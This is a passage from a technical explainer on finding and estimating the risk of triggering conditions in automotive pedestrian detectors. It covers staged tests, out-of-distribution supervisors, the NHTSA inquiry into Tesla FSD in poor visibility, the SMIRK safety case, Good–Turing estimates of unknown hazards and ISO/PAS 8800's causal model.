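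Step 4 matters because a phrase can fit the images without describing what causes the misses. For example, the detector misses 4% of pedestrians overall but 15 of 60 (25%) in one group, which the program describes as "person in front of a metal shutter". The team collects 200 new images of this kind, and the detector misses only 11 people, or 5.5%, so the phrase is too broad. With a narrower phrase, "person in front of a shutter with horizontal slats", the detector misses 44 of 200, or 22%.

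Unlike Adee's procedure, this does not require experts to name the condition themselves. But the program still depends on the labels, so any oversights in them carry over into its results.

### Separating a trigger from a correlate

Suppose the detector missed 30 of 1,500 pedestrians by day (2%) and 40 of 500 at dusk (8%). Dusk may look like the trigger. But people may wear darker clothes at dusk because the team recorded most of its evening images in winter, when the sun sets during the rush hour. The training set may also contain few images taken at dusk. A first step is to compare like with like:

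| | Light clothing | Dark clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 18 of 1,200 (1.5%) | 12 of 300 (4%) |
| Dusk | 3 of 150 (2%) | 37 of 350 (10.6%) |

Dusk makes little difference for people in light clothing. But we can't tell from the recordings whether dark coats at dusk trigger the network's errors, because the people wearing them then may also differ in other ways. For example, many of them might be commuters standing close together at bus stops.

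To find out, the team has to change one factor, keep the others the same and compare the miss rates. It places a dummy at a crossing on a closed road and drives towards it 200 times in each of five set-ups. The speeds, the positions and the dummy's movements are the same in each:

| Light | Coat | Background | Misses in 200 approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | Light | Dark hedge | 2 |
| Day | Dark | Dark hedge | 4 |
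| Dusk | Light | Dark hedge | 3 |
| Dusk | Dark | Dark hedge | 24 |
| Dusk | Dark | Pale wall | 5 |

Changing only the coat at dusk raises the misses from 3 to 24. If the coat had no effect, a split this uneven would occur by chance in fewer than 1 in 10,000 experiments. Changing only the background brings the misses back to 5. So neither dusk nor a dark coat is enough to cause the misses, and the triggering condition is low contrast between the person and the background in weak light.

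The gap in the training set requires a different experiment because it is not a condition of the scene. The team retrains the detector with 5,000 additional images of people in dark coats at dusk and, as a control, retrains another copy with 5,000 additional ordinary images. If the first copy misses the dummy in 7 of 200 approaches and the control misses it in 22, the gap explains most of the weakness. The low contrast is then the triggering condition, and the gap in the training set is a cause of the insufficiency that the low contrast activates.

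Staged tests are slow, so teams also edit images, for instance by recolouring a coat. The editing software may leave traces that affect the detector. A useful control is an edit that changes nothing visible, such as recolouring a blue coat in the same blue. If the miss rate rises after this edit too, the editing software is causing at least part of the effect.

### Inputs unlike the training data

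An out-of-distribution detector estimates how much an input differs from a network's training images. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, call such a detector a supervisor. They argue that the SOTIF process should produce a requirement for one, because driving in surroundings too different from the training data is a major hazard.

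They compared three supervisors, each of which gives the input x an anomaly score

A(x) = 1 − max P(y = j | x),

where P(y = j | x) is the probability that the input belongs to class j, and the maximum is over all classes. If the highest probability is 0.92, the anomaly score is 0.08. The simplest supervisor takes the probabilities directly from the network. A second, ODIN, first alters the image slightly in a way that affects familiar images more than unfamiliar ones. A third, OpenMax, uses the distance from the training examples to estimate the probability of an additional "unknown" class.

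Henriksson and colleagues trained four networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They then mixed in 10,000 images from each of three other sources: photographs of 200 kinds of object, house numbers from street views, and random noise. They set the threshold so that the supervisor rejected 95% of the foreign images, and counted how many ordinary ones it also rejected. For the simplest supervisor, the results were:

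| Network | Other photographs | House numbers | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 57% | 13% | 3% |
| VGG16 | 60% | 31% | 98% |
| WRN-28-10 | 46% | 27% | 4% |
| WRN-40-10 | 58% | 28% | 24% |

No supervisor was best throughout. VGG16 is the most worrying case because it was usually more confident about noise than about real photographs. With all three supervisors, a randomly chosen noise image received a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen ordinary image less than 35% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Henriksson and colleagues tuned each supervisor once rather than for each network, so careful tuning might improve the figures.

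The 2022 experiment used small pictures of single objects instead of street scenes, so its percentages are weak evidence of how a current detector in a car would perform. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations in Autonomous*, still propose out-of-distribution detection to reduce the risk from objects missing from a network's training data.

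One weakness of using a supervisor to find triggering conditions is that unusual images are rare, so most of the images it flags may be ordinary. Suppose a test fleet records 100,000 images, of which 100 are truly unusual, and the supervisor flags 95 of those. If it also flags 57% of the ordinary images, the team has to look through about 57,000 images, and only about one in 600 is unusual. If it flags 3% of the ordinary images, about one in 33 flagged images is unusual.

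The other weakness is that the images unfamiliar to a detector are not necessarily the ones in which it misses pedestrians. A detector may easily find a person in a carnival costume that appeared nowhere in its training set, but miss a woman in a dark coat on a wet evening, even though it was trained on a few such examples. A score based on class probabilities also can't be computed for a missed pedestrian, because the detector has produced no box to classify. The supervisor of an object detector therefore has to assess the whole image or each region of it.

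Other researchers measure how many of a network's neurons the test images activate, and create images that activate more. Henriksson and colleagues object that activating more neurons does not necessarily mean the test images resemble the unusual images that occur in real use.

### Crash investigations: a camera-based system in poor visibility

On 17 October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that, despite its name, the driver must supervise at all times. FSD relies on cameras alone, since Tesla began to move away from combining cameras with radar in mid-2021. At that time, Tesla also introduced software meant to recognise when the cameras see too little, which NHTSA calls the degradation detection system.

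NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), the notice that opened the case, describes the problem as a failure to "react appropriately" to reduced visibility. NHTSA's 2026 report of the same title, which closed the first stage on 18 March, describes it more narrowly as a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver. The investigators had identified nine crashes, which killed one person and injured one. In the crashes they reviewed, the system did not recognise common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

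NHTSA does not use the terms of ISO 21448, but its findings fit them. Glare and airborne dust are potential triggering conditions. They appear to activate two insufficiencies, one in the perception of vehicles ahead and one in the software that should detect poor visibility. Despite the first insufficiency, the driver could have prevented the crash if the second had not delayed or suppressed the warning.

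Tesla began work on an update to its degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, one day after reporting a fatal November 2023 crash to NHTSA. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. This analysis is a kind of intervention test, in which the software changes and the scene stays the same.

The first stage ended with an upgrade to an engineering analysis, a deeper examination that can lead to a recall. In a letter of 2 July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the regulator asked for information that would help to separate possible causes:

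- the greatest distance at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare;
- the number of training, validation and test examples with fog, glare or airborne dust for two versions of the software that recognises poor visibility;
- correct and false alarms, misses and thresholds for the same software;
- the time between the first appearance of an obscured view, its recognition and the alert to the driver.

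The distances would show how strongly each condition affects perception, much as a corruption test does. The example counts could reveal a gap in the data. The request for training sets also implies that the software for recognising poor visibility is a learned component, so it can have its own functional insufficiencies and triggers. In the letter, "triggering conditions" means the conditions that set off the system's reaction to poor visibility, which differs from ISO's meaning.

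Tesla had to reply by 12 August 2026. In October 2026, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reported that the analysis of the system was still under way and covered an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from 2,410,002 in the first stage.

Field data come from real scenes, but they make poor experiments. Nine crashes do not give a failure rate, because nobody has published how far the cars drove in glare or dust without crashing. NHTSA asked for monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model, but not by visibility. Limits in Tesla's internal data and labelling may also have led to under-reporting. The public can see even less. According to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, a trucking-press report published after the upgrade, nearly all of the 55 documents on NHTSA's page for the case were completely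 redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

A later crash shows how hard it is to identify the triggering condition from a single accident. Just before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of a California motorway and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The darkness, flares, emergency lights or unusual road layout could each have been a triggering condition. The driver reportedly said that he had been asleep with FSD switched on, but Digital Trends notes that investigators had not confirmed that the system was active, or that any visual limitation caused the crash. Investigators could use logs and video to check whether FSD was active. To test whether a visual limitation caused the crash, somebody would have to reproduce the scene and remove the lights, flares and cones one at a time.

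### Misses without a describable condition

Some misses depend on details that nobody would include in a scenario description, such as small changes in many pixels. A simplified detector shows why these changes can matter. Suppose the area around a pedestrian has 100 × 100 pixels with three colour values each, or 30,000 numbers between 0 and 1. The detector multiplies each number by a weight of +0.002 or −0.002, adds the results and converts the sum s into a score 1/(1 + e^(−s)). For one pedestrian the score is 0.55, just above the threshold of 0.5.

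Now someone changes every number by 1/255, the smallest step the camera can record, always in the direction that lowers the sum. Each change has a tiny effect, but together they lower s by 30,000 × 0.002/255 ≈ 0.24. The score falls to 0.49, and the car no longer detects the pedestrian, although no human could tell the two images apart. If the directions are random, the changes almost cancel out and typically alter s by only about 0.001. Damaging patterns therefore exist for many images, but ordinary camera noise rarely produces one.

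Real networks are more complicated, but Pavlitska and colleagues point to the same mechanism. They distinguish limitations caused by poor data or training, which developers can often correct, from limitations built into the networks. They write that the vulnerability to such patterns may be built in.

Deliberate manipulation of a car's images is a cybersecurity matter. Pavlitska and colleagues mention a sticker on a vehicle that leads a network to classify the vehicle as empty road. A tester can reproduce the sticker because it is part of the scene, unlike a pattern spread over all the pixels. For accidental changes, the team can shift each test image by one pixel or compress it slightly, and count how often the network's result changes. This measures instability but doesn't identify a triggering condition that anyone could avoid or test on the road.

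Misses can also depend on the training run. Training starts from random parameters and processes the images in random order, so two runs on the same data give different detectors. Suppose the team trains five copies, and each misses 40 of the same 1,000 pedestrians. All five miss the same 12 people. Some copies miss another 78 people whom other copies detect.

The 12 people missed by all five copies are the best place to look for triggers, since those misses must have a shared cause in the scene, the training data or the labels. No description of the scene can fully explain why the other 78 were missed, because another copy detected the person in exactly the same image. The scene may still matter. If 60 of the 78 are more than 35 m away, distance raises the probability of a miss without determining it. The customer receives only one of the five copies, and it misses a different set of people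 from the other four.

### Triggers after retraining

Manufacturers retrain their detectors to remove known triggers, and the new version can have new ones. Suppose the team compares the old and new versions on the same 10,000 encounters:

| | New version finds the pedestrian | New version misses the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version finds the pedestrian** | 9,875 | 25 |
| **Old version misses the pedestrian** | 60 | 40 |

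Total misses fall from 100 to 65, but the new version misses 25 pedestrians whom the old one found, and the old list of triggers does not explain these misses. Developers call such losses regressions. NHTSA found that the term appears often in Tesla's internal documents on system performance, and in its July 2026 letter it asked Tesla how it defines the term and requested comparisons between versions.

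To check whether the retraining has worked, the team needs fresh images of the old triggers, because a good result on the retraining images may only mean that the detector has learned those particular images. The team also has to search for new triggers. Corruption tests, simulation searches and subgroup discovery are largely automatic, so the team can repeat them for each version. Staged tests take longer, and evidence from crashes accumulates only after the new version is on the road.

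Some triggering conditions are more likely than others to persist after retraining. Fog removes contrast before the image reaches the network, and glare can overload the sensor, so retraining cannot restore what the camera never recorded. Weaknesses that come from the training data, such as the one with slatted shutters, are easier to remove but may reappear in a later version. The supervisor also needs a new check after retraining, because a rejection threshold that suited the old version may be wrong for the new one. Henriksson and colleagues saved each network after every ten passes through the training data, and found that outlier detection improved as the network improved and was sensitive to the stage of training.

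In November 2026 Tesla began distributing version 15 of FSD to a first group of users. According to Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), which reproduces the release notes, it has a new vision encoder, the part of the network that processes camera images, and Tesla claims a 25-fold improvement in the rate of critical interventions. The nine crashes in NHTSA's investigation happened with earlier versions. Even if the claim is correct, an average over all interventions does not measure how the new version performs in glare or dust. The release also makes driver monitoring less strict in the profiles for faster driving, so if one of the old triggers persists, the driver may be slower to intervene.

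## Estimating the risk from known and unknown triggering conditions

The emergency-brake team now has a list of triggering conditions and a detector that still misses some people. Before release, the team has to estimate the risk from the conditions on the list and from those that nobody has found yet.

### Acceptance criteria and validation targets

An acceptance criterion limits harm on the road, for example to a certain number of severe injuries per hour of driving. A team cannot observe this rate before the car goes on sale, so it sets validation targets that it can measure in tests. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) describes these targets as values a team can use to argue that it has met the acceptance criterion, and notes that one criterion may need several targets.

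Werling and colleagues require a positive risk balance, meaning that the system must cause fewer injuries than human drivers do at every level of severity. In their illustration, people driving for a billion hours suffer 140 severe and 10 fatal injuries. The limit for severe or worse injuries is then 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which the developers divide by a safety factor greater than 1. They count only crashes that the system causes.

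Even without the safety factor, a fleet would have to drive about 20 million hours with no such injury to show with 95% confidence that it meets this limit. A thousand cars driving ten hours a day would need five and a half years, and strictly speaking would have to start again after each retraining. Werling and colleagues call this problem the "approval trap". To avoid it, a team has to break the risk into parts that it can measure separately.

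### Burton's safety contract

Burton considers a requirement such as "detect a pedestrian in the road" too superficial. Developers also have to define what counts as a pedestrian, at what distance and degree of occlusion the system must find one, and how many consecutive errors the car can tolerate. He writes the refined requirement as a safety contract:

for all i ∈ I: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i)).

Here I is the set of possible inputs, and M(i) is the machine-learning system's output for input i. A is the set of assumptions about the ODD and the rest of the car, and G is the set of guarantees that the output must meet. For the emergency brake, A might be that a pedestrian is in the lane, the street is lit and the car is travelling at 60 km/h or less. G might be that the system reports the pedestrian early enough for the car to stop.

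Nobody can check every input, so Burton replaces the universal claim with a probability. Let P(i) be the probability of meeting input i in the ODD. The system is acceptably safe if

Σ P(i) over inputs that satisfy A and G ÷ Σ P(i) over inputs that satisfy A ≥ AC.

The left side is the probability that the system meets its guarantees when the assumptions hold. AC is the acceptance criterion, here a minimum probability of success rather than a maximum level of harm.

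P(i) is unknown, and Burton writes that nobody can characterise it perfectly for a system as complex as automated driving. He therefore uses a measured failure rate instead:

λ = (number of tested inputs that satisfy A but violate G) ÷ (number of tested inputs that satisfy A),

with the condition 1 − λ > AC. The probabilities have disappeared from this formula. Every tested input counts once, which amounts to assuming, as Burton acknowledges, that all inputs are equally likely.

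Suppose the team tests 9,000 encounters with pedestrians in dry daylight, of which 9 fail, and 1,000 on wet evenings, of which 50 fail. The measured failure rate is 59 in 10,000. If the acceptance criterion is 99%, the same detector passes or fails depending on where people drive the car:

| | Share of wet evenings | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| Test set | 10% | 99.41% |
| Dry city | 2% | 99.80% |
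| Rainy city | 20% | 98.92% |

Burton recommends choosing test inputs that reflect the expected distribution in the ODD. He also wants the test set to be able to reveal failures, which favours difficult scenes. These aims conflict because a representative sample contains few difficult scenes. A team can satisfy both by testing each condition separately and weighting each result by how often that condition occurs.

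### Adding up the known conditions

Werling and colleagues calculate the injury rate for a short-lived traffic scenario as a product: how often the scenario occurs, the probability that the car then behaves hazardously, the probability that this leads to a collision, and the probability that the collision injures someone. Applying the same idea to each triggering condition gives

R = N × (Σ e_k · q_k · s_k + U).

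N is the number of encounters with pedestrians per hour, and e_k, the exposure, is the share of encounters in which condition k is present. q_k is the probability of a hazardous error sequence, such as 21 missed frames in a row, and s_k is the probability that this sequence injures someone. U is the corresponding sum for undiscovered conditions. The conditions must not overlap, or the same encounter would count twice.

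Invented figures for the emergency brake show how the known terms compare:

| Condition | Exposure e | Hazardous error sequence q | Product e · q |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of those below | 95% | 0.01% | 9.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Dark coat on a wet evening | 4% | 1% | 40 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Low contrast at dusk | 0.99% | 2% | 19.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Low sun, dark clothing and occlusion together | 0.01% | 40% | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |

The products add up to about 73 × 10⁻⁵, or one failure to brake in 1,360 encounters. The combination with a 40% failure rate contributes only 5% of this total, while wet evenings contribute 55%. If the team can fix only one weakness, it should fix the one that causes the failures on wet evenings. People on a street that faces the low sun would still often meet the combination with the 40% failure rate, although it is rare overall.

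Exposure to a triggering condition can be so low that a team accepts a system that always fails when the condition occurs. Werling and colleagues give the example of a tree that falls between the car and the vehicle ahead in a motorway traffic jam. They assume that the car never reacts and always hits the tree, and that 10% of these collisions cause severe injury. The result is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ severe injuries per hour, or 0.4% of the human rate in their illustration, so they set no requirement for falling trees.

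If a risk estimate sorted every encounter into "detected" and "missed", a late detection that still lowers the impact speed would count as a complete failure. Recording the distance at which each sensor detects the object avoids this. The estimate also needs to model shared influences such as rain, which can both shorten detection distances and lengthen stopping distances. A team that treats the two as independent will underestimate how often they coincide.

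### How many encounters a rare condition needs

To estimate q for one condition, the team needs independent encounters under that condition. If the true probability of a miss is p, the probability of getting through n encounters without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that p is below 1%, the team needs

0.99ⁿ < 0.05,

which first holds at n = 299. About 300 encounters without a single miss are therefore enough. If one miss occurs, the team needs 473 encounters in total. For small p, the number without a miss is roughly 3/p.

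The detector's true miss rate has to be well below 1% for it to have a good chance of passing. At 0.5%, it gets through 299 encounters without a miss only 22% of the time. At 0.1%, it does so 74% of the time.

If a triggering condition is present in one encounter in 10,000, a test car needs about 3 million encounters in ordinary driving to meet it 300 times, which takes 300,000 hours at ten encounters an hour. Staging the condition on a closed road reduces this to 300 approaches, but 300 approaches to the same dummy in the same coat show only how the detector handles that coat. In an example from Werling and colleagues, engineers re-enact a rare scenario 1,000 times on a test track, drawing the positions, angles and speeds from a distribution fitted to data from customers' cars. They estimate exposure to the scenario from the fleet data and the probability of failure from the track tests.

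A condition with 0.01% exposure and a miss rate below 1% adds at most one hazardous miss per million encounters. The dark coat on a wet evening has 4% exposure, so the team would have to show a miss rate below 0.0025% to meet the same limit, which takes about 120,000 encounters under that condition. Common conditions therefore need far more staged tests than rare ones to meet the same limit. In ordinary driving, testing either condition takes about 3 million encounters in total.

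### SMIRK, a published example

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson et al., 2022) presents a complete safety case for the learned component of SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency brake that runs only in a simulator. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. In SMIRK, a radar detects an object on a collision course, a neural network classifies it as a pedestrian or not from the camera image, and an anomaly detector rejects images that differ too much from the training data. The operational design domain (ODD) covers rural roads in clear daylight, at speeds up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

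Borg and colleagues set these requirements for objects less than four seconds from a collision:

- The component finds at least 93% of pedestrians within 80 m.
- It misses no more than 7% within 50 m.
- It produces no more than one false alarm per 1,000 images within 80 m.
- In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, it misses a pedestrian within 80 m in no more than one image.
- It locates pedestrians to within 50 cm.
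- It processes at least ten images a second.

An independent team tested the component on 208,884 images that the developers had not used. The images showed three people (a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker) and two simple shapes, cubes and pyramids. The share of images in which the component missed the pedestrian, calculated from the published counts, was as follows:

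| Group | Network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|
| All pedestrians | 2.1% | 3.5% |
| Nearer than 50 m | 0.2% | 3.4% |
| Running | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| Walking | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| Partly outside the image | 16.0% | 21.9% |
| Woman in business clothes | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Construction worker | 0.1% | 3.8% |
| Child | 6.1% | 6.4% |

Most of the component's misses of the child were beyond 80 m, where the requirements do not apply. Within 80 m, it missed the child in only 0.6% of images. Pedestrians partly outside the image are more worrying, since a person stepping into the road enters the camera's view from the side. Only 1,031 images showed such pedestrians, too few to affect the overall rate.

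The anomaly detector reduced false alarms from 2.1 to 0.15 per 1,000 images, and without it the component would have failed the false-alarm requirement. But it also raised misses within 80 m from 210 to 2,972. The construction worker accounts for over 90% of the additional misses. The developers had trained on two men in casual and business clothes and a woman in business casual clothes, so his work clothes were probably unfamiliar. In operation, SMIRK keeps rejecting any object it has rejected once, so one false rejection can cause a series of consecutive misses.

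Borg and colleagues concluded that the component met all its requirements, but for sequences of five images this depends on which failure limit is used. The limit is 1% of sequences in the written requirement and 3% in the test report. With the anomaly detector on, 2.3% of sequences failed, which meets only the 3% limit.

The testers also ran 25 complete braking scenarios, chosen from 2,430 possible combinations of parameter values so that every pair of values occurred at least once. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started 15 m and 20 m ahead of the car. Even if the scenarios had been a random sample, braking at the first opportunity in all 25 would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 11%.

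Borg and colleagues did not know how to specify the range of objects other than pedestrians in simulated training data, which contain only what someone adds. They gave all pedestrians the same radar signature, and they switched the anomaly detector off for objects closer than 10 m because it was unreliable there. They left the question of how the argument would change for a real car to later work. Their network was small even for 2022, so its miss rates are of little use for estimating those of current detectors.

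### Why frames are not encounters

The 208,884 verification images came from only 1,888 scripted scenarios, an average of about 111 images each. Because misses cluster in consecutive images, images from the same scenario carry much less information than the same number of independent ones. A standard approximation from survey statistics is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of images, m the number per scenario and ρ the correlation between misses within a scenario. If ρ is 0.1, SMIRK's images are worth about 17,000 independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, they are worth about 3,700, and if all images from a scenario succeed or fail together, about 1,900.

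The rule of 300 applies to encounters rather than images, because at ten images a second, 300 images could come from half a minute of video of one pedestrian. Encounters can also depend on each other, as when a team records 300 pedestrians on the same wet evening through the same dirty windscreen. SMIRK's 1,848 scenarios with pedestrians varied in speed, angle and distance, but they included only three people, so the sample size for the effect of clothing and build is three.

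Correlated images cause another problem if they appear in both the training and the test data, because the network is then tested on images very similar to those it was trained on. Borg and colleagues kept all images from each sequence together when they divided their development data.

### Conditions that nobody has found

The unknown term U covers triggering conditions that have not yet been identified, so a team cannot stage them. The team can still learn about them from how often it encounters new ones. A discovery curve plots the number of different triggering conditions found against the distance driven. If the curve is still rising steadily, many conditions probably remain to be found.

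The heavy-tailed example from Koopman and Widen's argument had 10,000 hazards, each of which a car meets once in 100 million km. Compare it with a case that has only 100 hazards, each of which the car meets once in 200,000 km. After a million km, the test fleet has found almost the same number in both:

| Expected values | 10,000 very rare hazards | 100 less rare hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Found after 500,000 km | 50 | 92 |
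| Found after 1 million km | 99.5 | 99.3 |
| Of these, met exactly once | 99 | 3.4 |
| Distance between encounters with unfound hazards | 10,100 km | 297,000 km |

The number of hazards met exactly once reveals the difference. Suppose condition i causes a hazardous miss r_i times per kilometre on average, and the misses occur independently. After n kilometres, the probability that the fleet has not yet found the condition is e^(−n·r_i), and in that case it adds r_i to the unknown rate. The probability that the fleet has met it exactly once is n·r_i·e^(−n·r_i), which is n times as much as its expected contribution to the unknown rate. Adding up all conditions gives the Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing:

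unknown rate ≈ f₁ / n,

where f₁ is the number of conditions met exactly once. With 99 such conditions in a million km, the estimate is one unfound hazard every 10,100 km, as in the table. If n is the number of encounters instead of kilometres, the formula estimates the probability per encounter of a hazardous miss from an unfound condition. Multiplying this by a probability of injury gives U.

Correlated frames can make this estimate far too low. If the fleet meets a new condition once and the detector misses the person in 20 consecutive images, a team that counts images will record the condition 20 times. Hardly any condition then appears exactly once, so f₁ and the estimated unknown risk fall towards zero. The same happens if the test cars drive the same route every day and pass the same slatted shutter 50 times.

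The estimate also depends on how people group the misses. Giving each miss its own description, instead of filing every unexplained one under "dusk", produces many more conditions that occur only once. Misses that no one can describe, which are common with neural networks, make the grouping partly arbitrary. The estimate covers only the software version, routes and seasons tested, and only the misses that somebody noticed.

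Capture–recapture, a method biologists use to count animals, can estimate the number of unknown triggering conditions from two independent searches. Suppose a simulation search finds 20 triggering conditions and the test fleet finds 15, with 10 in common. The fleet found half of the conditions that the simulation found, so it probably found about half of all conditions, and the total is about 15 / 0.5 = 30. The two searches together found 25, so about 5 remain unknown. If both searches tend to find the same easy conditions, the overlap is too large and the estimate too low. Borg and colleagues used capture–recapture on the findings of independent reviewers to estimate how much work remained on their specifications, but they did not apply it to triggering conditions.

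### From the vehicle's limit to a target for the network

All these calculations need a target to compare the result with. Burton writes that teams can refine acceptance criteria and validation targets and allocate them to subsystems such as perception. Werling and colleagues find ISO 21448 vague on how to do this and argue that ISO/PAS 8800 does not fill the gap. It assumes that developers have already used the two older standards to turn the vehicle's risk limit into error rates and other measurable requirements for the AI component. Werling and colleagues say this assumption does not hold for Level 3 systems and above.

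SMIRK supports their objection, although it is only a Level 1 system. Borg and colleagues took the 93% detection rate from an example in AMLAS, a University of York guideline for safety cases, and checked that it worked in their simulator. They did not derive it from an acceptable number of injuries, so nobody can say whether 93% is too low or higher than necessary for the car as a whole.

Werling and colleagues show how a team could derive such a target, using a vehicle that has stopped partly in the automated car's lane. They allow 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour for this scenario. It occurs once every 50 hours, always ends in a collision if the car does not react, and kills someone in 10% of collisions. The car may therefore fail to react with a probability of at most

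10⁻⁹ / (0.02 × 1 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷.

Directly estimating a failure probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁷ per trial would take about 2 million trials without a failure, based on the formula (failures + 1) / (trials + 2). This formula gives an average estimate. Being 95% confident that the probability is no higher would take about 6 million trials without a failure.

They therefore rely on three sensors, two of which must detect the obstacle, as in their pedestrian example. If the three fail independently and equally often, each may fail in about one encounter in 2,450, since 3p² ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁷ gives p ≈ 4.1 × 10⁻⁴. A team can test for that rate. But if heavy spray blinds two sensors at once in one encounter in 10,000, the car fails 200 times as often as its limit allows, however good each network is on its own. A target for the network is therefore valid only with an estimate of how often the other sensors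 fail at the same time.

Werling and colleagues model the dependencies between sensors, weather and traffic in a network of probabilities and simulate it many times. In their example, the first result was 1.12 × 10⁻⁶ severe or worse injuries per hour, more than seven times the limit for the whole system. Because the obstacles came from congestion in the next lane, they limited how much faster the car may drive than the traffic there, rather than requiring better sensors.

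The figures are illustrative, and BMW's system drives only in motorway traffic jams, at up to 60 km/h. An emergency braking system in a city has to handle far more kinds of people, clothing and backgrounds, so its team would need much more data to build such a model, and the unknown term would probably be larger.

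## How ISO/PAS 8800 classifies the causes of AI errors

To lower its detector's measured miss rate, the emergency-brake team has to find out why the detector is weak. In ISO 21448, the chain of causes starts with that weakness. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024 and already being revised, extends the chain back to the requirements, design and data behind the weakness.

### Machine learning in ISO 21448

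The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 covers machine learning in Annex D.2. According to its introduction, ISO/PAS 8800 harmonises the concepts in that annex with those in ISO/TS 5083, a specification for automated driving systems that was still in preparation at the time. It also adds specific guidance on defining safety requirements for machine learning, analysing the safety of learned components, and producing evidence during development and operation. A team working only from ISO 21448 has to devise those steps itself.

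Czarnecki and Kuwajima noted in 2023 that SOTIF (ISO 21448) explicitly covers functional insufficiencies of AI components, while the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 does not cover them adequately. Pavlitska and colleagues write that neither standard explicitly mentions deep neural networks. That may be true of the term, but their comparison table lists machine-learning insufficiencies among the subjects of ISO 21448.

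According to Burton, ordinary software methods can prevent a division by zero in the programs that train and run a network, but they are poorly suited to finding a weakness in the trained network caused by a lack of suitable data.

### Burton's causal model

Burton starts from an established model of dependability, in which a fault causes an erroneous state that can lead to a failure, and adapts it to machine learning. He analyses a unit that he calls the ML system. It includes the training data, the network's architecture, the trained model and the post-processing, which is software that checks or corrects the model's outputs. For the woman in the dark coat, his chain runs as follows:

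1. The training data contain few people in dark coats on wet evenings. This limitation is the cause.
2. The trained model therefore generalises poorly to such people. This is the insufficiency.
3. The woman steps off the kerb in the rain. Her appearance in these conditions is the triggering input.
4. The model gives her a score of 0.42, below the threshold. This is the error.
5. Post-processing may compensate for the error, for instance by comparing the image with radar data.
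6. If the compensation is insufficient and the error can lead to an unsafe action, Burton counts it as a safety-related failure.

Limitations of the architecture can also cause insufficiencies. Burton's other examples of causes include distributional shift, where conditions on the road have changed from those in the training data, and ontological uncertainty, where developers know too little about what the system may encounter. Another is a lack of scalable oversight, where people do not have the resources to check the system's behaviour on enough examples.

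Burton applies the model to a pedestrian detector. An excerpt from his analysis:

| Error | Insufficiency | Cause | Measure in development | Measure on the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrian | Lack of generalisation | Under-specification, too little oversight | Balanced training set | Comparison with sensor data |
| Missed pedestrian | Lack of robustness | Network reacts to minor changes in the input | Training on deliberately disturbed images | Certificates of robustness |
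| False alarm | Lack of generalisation | Distributional shift | None | Out-of-distribution detection |
| Wrong class | Unreliable confidence values | Uncalibrated scores | Rescaling of the scores | None |

Lack of generalisation appears twice, with a different cause and remedy each time. One cause is an unbalanced training set, which the team can correct by adding images. The other is a new kind of vehicle that has appeared on the roads since training. The training images could not have included it, so the car needs software that recognises unfamiliar inputs. The team has to know the cause as well as the insufficiency to choose between these remedies.

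Burton also considers diagnostic coverage, the proportion of each class of error that measures on the road catch. Suppose the detector misses 20 pedestrians in 10,000 because it generalises poorly and 5 because it lacks robustness. A comparison with radar catches 90% of the generalisation misses, and another check catches 20% of the robustness misses. This leaves 2 generalisation misses and 4 robustness misses. Poor robustness caused only a fifth of the model's errors but two thirds of those that get through, so the team should work on robustness next.

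Burton proposed that the standards then in preparation, including ISO/PAS 8800, should refer to a causal model of this kind. ISO/PAS 8800 includes a causal model for the sources of functional insufficiencies in AI systems, but its introduction traces the concepts to ISO 21448's annex and ISO/TS 5083. Burton's paper is therefore a precursor and not necessarily the source.

### AI system, AI component and AI model

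Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, a case study from the Swedish research institute RISE, describe the terms that ISO/PAS 8800 uses for the parts of a system. An AI system is an element that contains one or more AI components. A component can be an AI model, such as a trained network with its parameters, or a program that prepares the model's inputs or processes its outputs. For the emergency brake, the terms and documents could divide up like this:

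| Part | Term | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Complete emergency-braking function | Item | ISO 26262, with ISO 21448 for hazards without faults |
| Pedestrian-detection unit | AI system | ISO/PAS 8800 |
| Trained network in that unit | AI model | ISO/PAS 8800 |
| Conventional program that corrects the image's brightness | AI component without a model | ISO 26262 |
| Conventional braking controller | Element without AI | ISO 26262 |

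A conventional program can therefore be part of an AI system and still fall under ISO 26262. The program that discards boxes with low scores is another example. A mistyped threshold in that program is a fault under ISO 26262, while ISO/PAS 8800 covers the network's low score for the woman in the dark coat.

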